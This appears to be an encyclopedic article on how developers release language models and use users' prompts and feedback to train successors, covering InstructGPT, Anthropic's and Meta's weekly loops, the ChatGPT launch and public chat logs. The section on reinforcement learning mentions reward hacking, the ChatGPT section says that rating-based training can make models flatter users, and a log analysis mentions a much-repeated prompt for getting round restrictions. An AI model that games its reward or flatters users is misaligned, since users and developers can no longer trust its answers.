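# Deploy-and-iterate data loops for language models: releasing an early model to collect better training data

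## What a deploy-and-iterate loop is and what data it yields

In a deploy-and-iterate loop, a developer improves a language model by releasing it, collecting data from its users, training a successor on that data, and releasing the successor to collect more. Users here are people who use the model for their own purposes and are not paid to produce data. The alternative is to pay contracted labellers to write prompts, write answers or judge answers under the developer's instructions. Most training data for well-known models draws on both groups. The case for the loop rests on a suspicion that labellers guess wrong about what people will ask a model, and that the surest way to find out is to give people the model and observe what they ask.

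### From pretrained model to assistant

To build a language model, a developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting pretrained model has been trained to continue text rather than to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a note on the calendar for 2009.

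A prompt is the text a person sends to a model. To make a pretrained model respond usefully to prompts, developers collect two kinds of data from people. A demonstration is an answer a person writes for the model to imitate. A preference comparison is a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Because this judgement is relative, it is informative even when both answers are wrong.

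Supervised fine-tuning uses the demonstrations. It continues next-word training on prompts paired with chosen answers, which makes those answers more probable after those prompts. Developers normally train the model to predict only the words of the answer, so that it doesn't also learn to imitate the questioner.

The comparisons go into a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, as a prediction of how well people will judge the answer. For each comparison the training minimises the loss

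−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70, so training would make a larger adjustment to correct the mistake. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score would not change it, and a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

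In reinforcement learning, the main model writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method is attractive because no person has to read these answers. This is also its weakness, because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model's scores can rise without its answers getting better, a problem researchers call reward hacking. To limit it, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its supervised starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same stages and adds that companies with a product in service rarely run them only once, and keep revising the preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models.

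### One turn of the loop

In the first turn of the loop, before there are any users, labellers write prompts and demonstrations. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on them, perhaps adding a round of comparisons and reinforcement learning. The resulting model only has to be good enough that people will bother to use it.

The developer then opens the model to users and logs their prompts, the model's answers, any ratings, and what each user did next. Raw logs make poor training data because they contain near-duplicates, personal details, too many conversations from a few heavy users, and deliberate misuse. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used an automatic classifier to estimate that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations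 or sent toxic messages. The developer has to keep the model from imitating these users, but discarding their conversations isn't obviously right, since the next model should behave well when provoked.

After filtering, the developer samples users' prompts. Labellers write demonstrations for some prompts and compare several of the model's answers for each of the others. The developer then runs supervised fine-tuning, trains a new reward model and applies reinforcement learning. It should then test the new model on prompts from people whose data never entered training, so that familiarity with a particular customer's requests does not inflate the result. A developer with enough traffic can also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares their behaviour. If the new version does well enough, the developer releases it and uses its logs for the next round.

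### The bootstrapping problem

Even a developer whose pretrained model already has many customers may find little useful data in the logs, so labellers have to write the first prompts. People fit their requests to what a model can do. Somebody who wants a frog story from a pretrained model does not ask for one, because the model may simply continue the request. It works better to type the opening of the story and let the model continue it, or to paste in two frog stories and leave room for a third. Users send plain instructions such as "write a story about a wise frog" in large numbers only once they have a model that follows them.

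OpenAI lacked suitable prompts when it built InstructGPT, a version of its pretrained model GPT-3 for following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that instruction-like prompts "weren't often submitted" to the ordinary GPT-3 models. They therefore asked labellers to invent varied tasks, to write instructions with several worked examples, and to write prompts based on the uses people had described when joining the waiting list for OpenAI's programming interface. These descriptions substituted for usage logs, but they didn't show what people would actually type into a model. OpenAI then gave users an early model fine-tuned only on demonstrations and used their prompts in later training.

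The same mismatch turned up in testing, because customers had sent different kinds of requests to GPT-3 and InstructGPT, even though both models came from one company and used the same interface. Ouyang and colleagues therefore evaluated their models separately on each set of prompts. The GPT-3 prompts were mostly not instructions, and the InstructGPT prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

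The problem probably continues after the first release. Few people will ask a model to repair a large program until a model can sometimes do it, so each gain in ability should bring requests that are almost absent from earlier logs. If so, data from a single round of collection goes out of date even when the developer collects it well, which is the main argument for a loop rather than a one-off release.

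### Prompts, explicit feedback and implicit feedback

A release yields prompts, explicit feedback and implicit feedback, and a developer can use any one of these without the others.

Prompts come from every user, including the many who never rate anything. They show what people want from the model, but not whether the model provided it.

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. BlenderBot 3 let users mark each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and, after a thumbs-down, give a reason: off topic, nonsensical, inappropriate or something else. In the 227,000 conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed, 31% of users rated something, but they liked only 2.3% of the chatbot's messages and disliked about as many, leaving more than 95% unrated. The ratings were also noisy. When crowdworkers later judged a sample of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical,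 they found 53% of them good. The crowdworkers may have been wrong too, but the two groups clearly applied different standards. Some products instead show users two answers side by side and ask which they prefer. According to Lambert, whether these choices are used for training or only to compare models depends on the product.

Implicit feedback is evidence of how satisfied users are, drawn from things they already do, such as correcting the model, rephrasing a request, or accepting an edit it proposed. It is plentiful and takes no extra effort from users, but it is hard to interpret. For example, a person who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

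A model can be trained on user data without being trained on users' opinions. For InstructGPT, customers supplied prompts, while about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. This approach gives the developer realistic requests and control over how answers are judged. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers see only the text of a prompt and may mistake what its writer wanted. Users know what they meant, but they may reward flattery and agreement when they judge answers to their own questions. Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers as an open question, and observes that professional workforces still produce the datasets behind the most popular models. A developer who reports a gain from user data may therefore mean better prompts, ratings, or signals from behaviour, and evidence that one of these helps is not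 evidence that the others do.

### On-policy data and the distribution gap

The prompts in data from a model's use can be better suited to training than those in contracted data, and so can the answers.

A model's prompt distribution is the share of each kind of request it receives. The distribution gap is the difference between the prompts in the training data and the prompts that users send. Suppose a model gives a good answer to 90% of factual questions and to 60% of requests to rewrite a text. If labellers write four factual questions for every rewriting request, the developer will measure 84% good answers. If users send 30% factual questions and 70% rewriting requests, they will get 69%. The developer will have overrated the model and spent most of the training effort on what it already did well. Lambert's working principle is that the best prompts for fine-tuning resemble those of the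 intended use. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that deployment is hard to replace, since real users may choose different topics than crowdworkers do and may strain the system's safety in different ways. These possible differences are a reason to expect a gap, but developers can measure its size only from usage logs.

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained, and data is on-policy when that same version of the model generated the answers. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. On-policy data is useful because models differ in how they tend to answer. If a reward model was trained only on comparisons of an old model's answers, its training did not cover the faults of a new one, and its scores are least reliable where the new model has changed.

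Logs from a released model are on-policy for that model but one version out of date for its successor. This affects ratings more than prompts. A thumbs-down applies to one particular answer and becomes less relevant once the model no longer writes answers like it. A developer can still give an old prompt to the newest model and have labellers judge the new answer, which may be part of the appeal of taking only prompts from the logs.

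### Origins in search engines and dialogue research

Search engines ran loops of this kind long before language models did. In *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines*, Boyan, Freitag and Joachims (1996) built a search engine for some 30,000 pages at Carnegie Mellon University and recorded users' clicks instead of asking for ratings. When they compared three ranking methods, each looked by far the best on the clicks collected while it was in use, because people mostly click results near the top. The researchers corrected for this, tuned the ranking on the clicks, and put the tuned version into service alongside their hand-made one. Users clicked results at an average rank of 4.87 with the tuned version and 5.33 with the hand-made one. This completed the loop, but the researchers had only 88% confidence in the difference, so the result was not yet convincing.

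*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) introduced a better way to interpret clicks. A click shows that a page looked better than the pages the user passed over, not that it is good. If someone clicks the first, third and seventh results, they probably preferred the third to the second, and the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. This yields preference comparisons without asking users for them. About 20 researchers and students in Dortmund used Joachims's search engine for three weeks in autumn 2001 and produced 260 usable queries. He retrained the ranking on them, released it to the same group and mixed its results with Google's. Users clicked more of the retrained engine's top results on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13, with no difference on the remaining 46. The group was small and unusually uniform, which probably helped.

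Learning from rephrased prompts also has a precedent in web search. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) used the fact that people who fail to find something search again in different words. If someone clicks nothing after a first search but clicks a page after a later one, that page was probably a better answer to the first search than that search's top results. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, human judges agreed with preferences inferred this way 84.5% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (86.4%).

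The method also worked at scale. *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, 2006) used 12 million interactions with a major search engine to improve the accuracy of its ranking by as much as 31%. The system learned from paid judgements of search results which patterns of behaviour were associated with good pages. In its ruling on remedies in the Google search monopoly case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described query and click data as the raw material from which Google improves search, and noted that one of Google's ranking models similarly relies on both search logs and scores from human raters. The court also recorded that Google had considered using such data to pretrain its Gemini language models but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost.

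Dialogue researchers took up the idea before 2020. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) retrained a chatbot on examples from its own conversations, though these were with crowdworkers rather than users. The chatbot made small talk, in which both sides play the same role, so a satisfied partner's replies could serve directly as demonstrations. As Xu and colleagues point out, users' messages can't do this for an assistant, because users give it instructions and don't want instructions back. The developer gets plenty of prompts but still has to find good answers elsewhere.

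## How developers describe running the loop

OpenAI built InstructGPT from customers' prompts and contractors' answers and rankings. It is the first fully documented deploy-and-iterate loop for a language model, and the published details include the number of prompts from each source. Developers have since published much less. Two of the best-described projects from the same period as InstructGPT, at Anthropic and Meta, retrained their models in a loop without any users.

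### The InstructGPT data pipeline

According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the customers submitted their prompts to the early version of the model, which was trained only on demonstrations and deployed in January 2021. The InstructGPT models were in beta for more than a year before OpenAI made them the default in its API in January 2022.

For its very first models, OpenAI had labellers write three kinds of prompt: "plain", "few-shot" (with worked examples) and "user-based" (drawn from the waiting list). One few-shot prompt could produce several training examples. If a labeller asked for the mood of a tweet and supplied five tweets with their answers, OpenAI could make five training examples, each asking about one tweet and showing the other four as context.

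Ouyang and colleagues report that after OpenAI deployed an early model, it collected prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers try out models by hand. Customers who used an InstructGPT model there saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train further models on their data. The company left out production data, the requests that customers' applications sent to the model. This limits the data considerably, because Playground prompts show what people try while exploring, and the public that later used the finished applications may have wanted something else. OpenAI also stopped asking labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, partly because a Playground prompt gives little idea of how anyone would eventually use the output.

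OpenAI then removed duplicate prompts by looking for ones that shared a long opening, presumably because a customer who is adjusting a template sends nearly the same text many times. It kept at most 200 prompts per user and put all of a user's prompts into the same set, whether training, validation or testing. Annotators removed personal details from the training prompts. The training set for reinforcement learning had an average of about six prompts per user, which implies that roughly 5,200 people contributed to it.

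The customers' share of the training prompts rose at each stage, from 1,430 of 12,725 to 26,584 of 33,207 and then to all of them:

| Training stage | Labellers' prompts | Customers' prompts | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The first row overstates the labellers' share, because each few-shot instruction is counted several times. The order still makes practical sense. Labellers had to write prompts at the start, when customers had supplied few. For the reward model, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Since K answers contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the answers, so prompts from the logs need no human work beyond cleaning, and OpenAI could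 use logs for the whole set.

Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the last two stages continuously, each time collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers. In practice, most of their comparisons used answers from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and some used answers from models also trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore documented one full turn of the loop and the beginning of another.

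The researchers tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen set of examples. Their preferences changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, so InstructGPT's advantage did not depend on testing it with prompts written for InstructGPT. But InstructGPT had demonstrations, rankings, reinforcement learning and customers' prompts, all of which GPT-3 lacked, so these figures do not show how much each contributed.

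### Weekly iteration with paid workers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with it about any text-based task. At each turn they saw two answers and chose one to continue with. Anthropic reviewed only the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had supplied some 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated.

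The researchers made weekly updates because the reward model's scores become less trustworthy as they rise. Few of the answers it learned from were good enough to score highly, and reinforcement learning pushes the main model towards those high scores. So they trained the best model they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They trained a new reward model on the combined data, used it to train a new main model, then repeated the process. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers more alike, which would have narrowed the data, so they gave the workers several versions of the model at once.

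Workers' preferences became harder to predict as the loop went on. The final reward model picked the answer that workers preferred in 74% of comparisons from the original models and 67% of those from the weekly models, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

Bai and colleagues then ran a controlled test, which most developers have not done. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and another on the same number drawn equally from three sources: the original models, the weekly models, and an intermediate system that generated several answers (usually 16) and showed the one with the highest reward. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data. The test shows that fresher comparisons are more useful than an equal number of old ones. It doesn't isolate the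 effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from the intermediate system, and the researchers warn that the crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

Meta followed the same rhythm on a larger scale. In *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers describe weekly batches that eventually came to 1.4 million comparisons, and five successive versions of the chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was on a scale of four. Meta used these grades by adding a margin, m, to the usual loss:

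−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

Meta used a larger margin in the reward model's loss when annotators had a clearer preference. If the chosen answer scores 1.5 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.20 without a margin and about 0.47 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores further apart when annotators saw a big difference. Before each new round, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's answers to keep the reward model up to date.

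Meta was hardly short of users, yet it reports that it put no Meta user data into its 27,540 demonstrations, and annotators wrote the prompts for its comparisons as well. Iteration and public release are therefore separable. Both companies got fresh judgements on the newest model's answers, which is the on-policy part of the loop's appeal, and both got them by paying for them. (Bai and colleagues even speak of "deploying" a model to crowdworkers, so the word in a technical paper need not mean that the public had access.)

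Neither company learned from this process what people ask when they want the answer for themselves. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a theoretical account of such a loop, modeled partly on Anthropic's weekly schedule. In each round, the developer draws prompts from a distribution d₀, obtains two answers to each from the current models, collects a preference and adds it to the data. d₀ stays the same even as the models change. If d₀ is wrong because twenty or so crowdworkers have different interests from the public, more rounds will not correct it.

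### The ChatGPT research preview

ChatGPT also began with paid workers. OpenAI (2022) says in its launch announcement that human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue, so requests that customers had typed into the Playground presumably helped train ChatGPT. To collect comparisons, trainers talked to the chatbot and ranked alternative versions of its messages. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

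The company released the result on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", to get users' feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Its more specific requests were nearly all for reports of faults: harmful answers that came up in ordinary use rather than through deliberate provocation, false positives and false negatives from the content filter, and risks the company had not thought of. A contest offered up to $500 in credits for useful reports. Engineers can act on this kind of feedback, as they would on a bug report, without training a model on users' conversations.

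The people involved have since put more emphasis on data. In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalls being "adamant to get feedback and data as quickly as we could". To keep the product small, the team left out saved conversations, which was the first feature users asked for. The team also considered training the model for two more weeks to improve it, and Turley is glad it didn't wait. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, says feedback has become one of the main ways to improve model performance, for example by training a model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. He concedes that this can make the model flatter users if the developer balances it badly. Both men were speaking more than two years after ChatGPT's very successful launch, and neither quantified how much feedback improved the models.

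The views OpenAI's staff held before the launch are more telling. Chen remembers that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, asked the model ten hard questions the night before and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that nobody there had thought the chatbot was really useful. The article also reported that the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn before changing course. Some evidence pointed the other way. The Verge (2024) reports that about a tenth of an early test group used the chatbot every day and that two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, though two people are a small sample.

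Chen thinks the developers misjudged whether anyone would want the model because people who build a model get used to its abilities and can no longer imagine seeing it for the first time. If he is right, this is decent evidence for the loop's main premise, since there is no obvious reason why contracted labellers would do better at guessing what the public would ask of the model.

The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed for the launch to beat competitors as well as to observe real use, even though some staff doubted that the product was ready. An earlier Atlantic report, which Willison (2023) quotes, describes a betting pool among employees on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people came within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, had not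 realised that the launch was happening.

### Gradual release as a safety argument

OpenAI also releases models early to learn how people misuse them, a reason that would hold even if user data did not improve the models' answers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) makes this case from OpenAI's two years of offering GPT-3 to outside developers. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware, but the hundreds of actors it detected and stopped were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

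OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long articles. When it studied longer outputs with a small group of customers, it found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and it came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. OpenAI also used some of this experience in training, without ratings. It built classifiers to detect content that broke its rules and used them to filter the text on which it pretrained later models.

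OpenAI says it starts with a private beta, limits how much each customer can send, reviews what customers propose to build, and widens access as it learns. It also admits that it had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have, and that it was slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no policy.

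One objection to this approach is that it tests models on the public. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents, observes that OpenAI's approach exposes current users to failures that the company may find and fix only after release. The objection is stronger for people who don't use the model, such as someone who receives model-written spam for a bogus medicine. That person never saw a notice about research previews and can't rate the model's output.

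OpenAI replies that keeping a model in the laboratory does not reveal its failures. Testers find only the problems they think to look for, and the record with GPT-3 suggests that they look for the wrong ones. A small first release limits how many people a failure can reach, and the developer can withdraw a version that goes wrong, as Chen says in the podcast. Chen also says that deliberating beforehand is no substitute for seeing how people respond.

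The reply is a good one as long as the release really is small and reversible. ChatGPT's release soon stopped being either. Within a week its audience had reached ten times the highest internal estimate, and OpenAI could hardly have withdrawn it after that. Some testing can also be done inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a model for long-running tasks to a limited number of people inside OpenAI. They ran into failures that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company counts this as evidence for iterative deployment, and it does confirm that use reveals faults that tests miss. But it happened before any public release, so it is at least as good an argument for a long period of internal use. Employees are unlikely to show how fraudsters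 and other strangers would misuse a model, though, so some outside access may be necessary to learn that.

This approach also depends on the next model being much like the current one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explicitly assumes that AI improves continuously, so a developer can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and society has time to adapt. If a model suddenly acquired a dangerous ability, the lessons from its predecessor would not cover it. The same document attributes OpenAI's early caution over GPT-2, which it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of malicious use, to an older view that powerful AI would arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and first author of *Lessons learned*, accused the company of rewriting history, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so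 the episode can equally be seen as an early and much more careful example of gradual release.

### User data in current system cards

A system card describes a new model and the developer's tests of it. In recent cards and accompanying summaries, developers confirm that they use user data, but in a sentence or less. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5, of November 2025, on a mixture of public data, private data and data from users who opted in, according to *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi's commentary on the model's card. For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that the mixture "may also include" what users sent in when giving feedback or reporting bugs, and material they expressly agreed to share for training.

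The word "may" leaves open whether any such data was used, and there is no figure for how much. Anthropic's list for Claude Opus 4.7, which came between these two models, includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but doesn't mention user data. The summaries more likely differ in thoroughness than reflect a decision to stop using user data for one model and then resume. That unevenness is a reason not to rely on them.

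Developers also use user prompts to test models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests taken from real use of its products and found that it handled them more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that does not train on user conversations could still use its logs to find where a model fails, then pay labellers to write training data for those cases.

Even a figure for the quantity of user data would be hard to interpret, because a small amount of data can matter a great deal if the developer uses it late in training. OpenAI states in its public summary for the European Union that the text in GPT-6 Astra's training data came to more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A few hundred thousand conversations would be a tiny share of that. But InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data that pretraining had, by OpenAI's estimate, and it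 was enough to make labellers prefer a model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

### The missing comparison

Measuring what user data contributes requires training two models in the same way on the same number of examples, one with prompts from users and the other with prompts from labellers, and testing both on requests from new users. Developers rarely report such a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, with models at earlier stages of training, and with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the public task collections FLAN and T0, which differ from InstructGPT's data in both prompts and answers. They report no version of InstructGPT that went through every stage on labellers' prompts alone. Comparing the stages doesn't isolate the effect of user prompts either, because the customers' share of the prompts grew from 11% to 100%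 over the same steps in which the training method changed. Bai and colleagues held the quantity of data fixed in their comparison, but paid workers wrote the prompts on both sides.

Companies have little incentive to run and publish the comparison, because they would have to pay for an extra model that they expect to be worse, and competitors would learn from a clear result what their logs are worth. Some firms, such as the maker of the code editor Cursor, have published results from live tests of models trained on users' reactions. For the large assistants, though, the public mostly has statements like Chen's, from people who are well placed to know but also have a product to sell.

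## What usage logs show about the distribution gap

A developer can check whether its training prompts resemble users' prompts, without training a second model, by sorting both sets into categories and comparing the share in each. OpenAI's contractors sorted the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model. Ouyang and colleagues report that 45.6% of these prompts asked for a new piece of text, such as a story, and 11.2% asked for ideas. About 18% were classification or question answering, and the rest were mostly chat, rewriting and summarising.

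### Academic tasks and real requests

Most public training data for language tasks had a very different balance, and OpenAI tested how much this mattered. FLAN and T0 are collections of public datasets, covering tasks such as classification and translation, with a written instruction added to each task. OpenAI fine-tuned its largest GPT-3 model on about a million examples from each collection and compared the two resulting models with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this is because researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can grade, which are a small part of what customers want, and because the inputs in those datasets are not varied enough.

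Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. InstructGPT also went through reinforcement learning on labellers' rankings, while the FLAN and T0 models had only supervised fine-tuning. The answers differed as well, since the correct answer to a classification task may be a single word.

OpenAI's model trained only on demonstrations is a fairer comparison because, like the FLAN and T0 models, it had no reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the FLAN model to it 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8% of the time, so the data mattered even without the extra training stage. But contractors had written 89% of the prompts behind those demonstrations, which means that data with few customer prompts had already done much better than the public collections. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a gap between academic datasets and customers'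 requests, but weak evidence of a gap between labellers' prompts and customers' requests.

In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, a separate team (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared academic data with requests to ChatGPT. They took 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, where people upload their ChatGPT conversations through a browser extension, and 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face, where researchers share data and models. GPT-4 labeled the task in each ShareGPT request, and the team grouped the labels. Three graduate students checked 100 of the labels and found none entirely wrong.

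Question answering and classification accounted for more than two-thirds of the academic collection. On ShareGPT, 21.3% of requests were for help with writing and 19.9% for help with code. About another 23% were for analysis, evaluation, discussion, advice, planning or design, which academic datasets rarely covered. One user wanted a driving route from London to Nice and back to Calais in an electric car, with charging stops and at most five hours of driving a day. Such requests have no single correct answer, which probably explains why few researchers had built datasets of them.

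These figures also have limits. A count of public datasets shows what researchers study, and a company's own training set may be quite different. ShareGPT's users chose which conversations to upload, presumably the ones they thought worth showing to others.

### What a mismatch costs

A worked example shows how to measure such a gap and how it affects a dataset's value. Suppose users send prompts in roughly InstructGPT's proportions, and a developer has 10,000 training examples that lean heavily towards academic tasks. Each task's share of the training data is invented.

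| Kind of prompt | Users' share (p) | Training share (q) | Weight (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and brainstorming | 57% | 10% | 5.7 |
| Classification and question answering | 18% | 80% | 0.225 |
| Other | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |

The total variation distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the differences in share:

½ (|0.57 − 0.10| + |0.18 − 0.80| + |0.25 − 0.10|) = 0.62.

A distance of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. Here the developer would have to replace 62% of the examples to match what users send. The distance also limits how far a model's score on the training mix can be from its score with users, in this case to 62 points. A model that always succeeded at classification and question answering and always failed at everything else would reach that limit, scoring 80% on the training mix and 18% with users.

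The developer could keep the examples and give each one a weight, so that those of a rare kind count for more. The 1,000 generation examples would then count as 5,700, the 8,000 classification and question-answering examples as 1,800, and the remaining 1,000 as 2,500. This produces the right mix, but more than half of the total weight now rests on a tenth of the data. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

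(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 10,000² / 39,145 ≈ 2,550.

If results vary by about the same amount within each kind of prompt, an average over the 10,000 examples, weighted to match users' mix of prompts, is only as precise as a plain average over 2,550 prompts drawn at random from the usage logs. Discarding examples until the mix matched would be worse. It would leave only 1,754, because the set has 1,000 generation examples and they would have to make up 57% of the total.

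Reweighting fails when the training set has no examples of a kind of prompt. The weight is the users' share divided by the training share, so it is undefined when the training share is zero. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, planning makes up 2.7% of requests. If the training set contains no plans, the model will not see any, however the developer weights the other examples. If ten of 10,000 training examples are plans, each gets a weight of 27, and the model will probably memorise them rather than learn to plan.

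Broad categories can hide a mismatch between training data and usage. If a training set had the same share of prompts in every category as real usage, the measured distance would be zero, even if all its "generation" prompts asked for product descriptions while users wanted short stories. Splitting a category into finer ones can raise the distance but never lower it, so any published figure is a minimum for the prompts it covers.

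Models can sometimes handle kinds of prompts that are rare or missing in their training data, because they generalise. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages. But it often replied to those instructions in English, as one would expect given how few examples it had seen in other languages.

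### Free chatbots and their publics

Companies rarely publish their logs, so researchers have set up free chatbots to collect their own. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, it gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, an automatic classifier put 61.9% of opening prompts under help with writing, 13.6% under analysis or explaining decisions, 6.7% under coding, 6.3% under factual questions and 6.1% under mathematics.

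*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. They took place on the team's free site, where visitors could chat with one of 25 models or compare two side by side. The team grouped the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity. Most of the prompts were about coding and software.

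Coding was therefore a small minority of requests on one free site and most of them on the other, even though the sites had about the same number of visitors and ran partly in the same months. Differences in method explain some of this gap. Zheng and colleagues included follow-up messages and dropped very short and very long prompts, while Zhao and colleagues classified only opening prompts. But the sites also attracted different people. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Zhao and colleagues thought their users came mostly from the IT world, because of where they hosted the chatbot, and warned that coding might be over-represented, though it made up only 6.7% of the prompts they classified.

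People who visit a comparison site to test a model may ask it a riddle or try to make it misbehave, and don't necessarily need the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, consider WildChat closer to users' real needs than the LMSYS conversations, which they describe as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and sexually explicit prompts tend to come early.

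WildChat required no account, and people shared links to it on Reddit. OpenAI's content filter flagged 6% of users' messages, and nearly nine in ten of those were sexual. One prompt for getting around the model's restrictions appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, so message counts can overstate how many people use a model in a particular way. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring these logs, reports a distinct group of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a group about chemistry in the LMSYS data.

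Some of the traffic may come from scripts rather than people typing. Zheng and colleagues found two clusters full of near-identical prompts, which they suspect scripts submitted in bulk. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses a later and larger release of WildChat but leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards, because the daily counts of conversations and addresses show huge, irregular spikes. A developer also has to decide what counts as genuine use in its own logs before it can say what users want.

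### User logs against prompts written for training

Zhao and colleagues also compared WildChat with datasets that people or models had written for training. Experts wrote the prompts in Dolly, about 13,500 contributors wrote those in Open Assistant, and a language model generated those in Alpaca.

| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Mean length of a user message (tokens) | User messages flagged by OpenAI's filter |
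|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Language model | 20 | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowd contributors | 33 | 0.53% |
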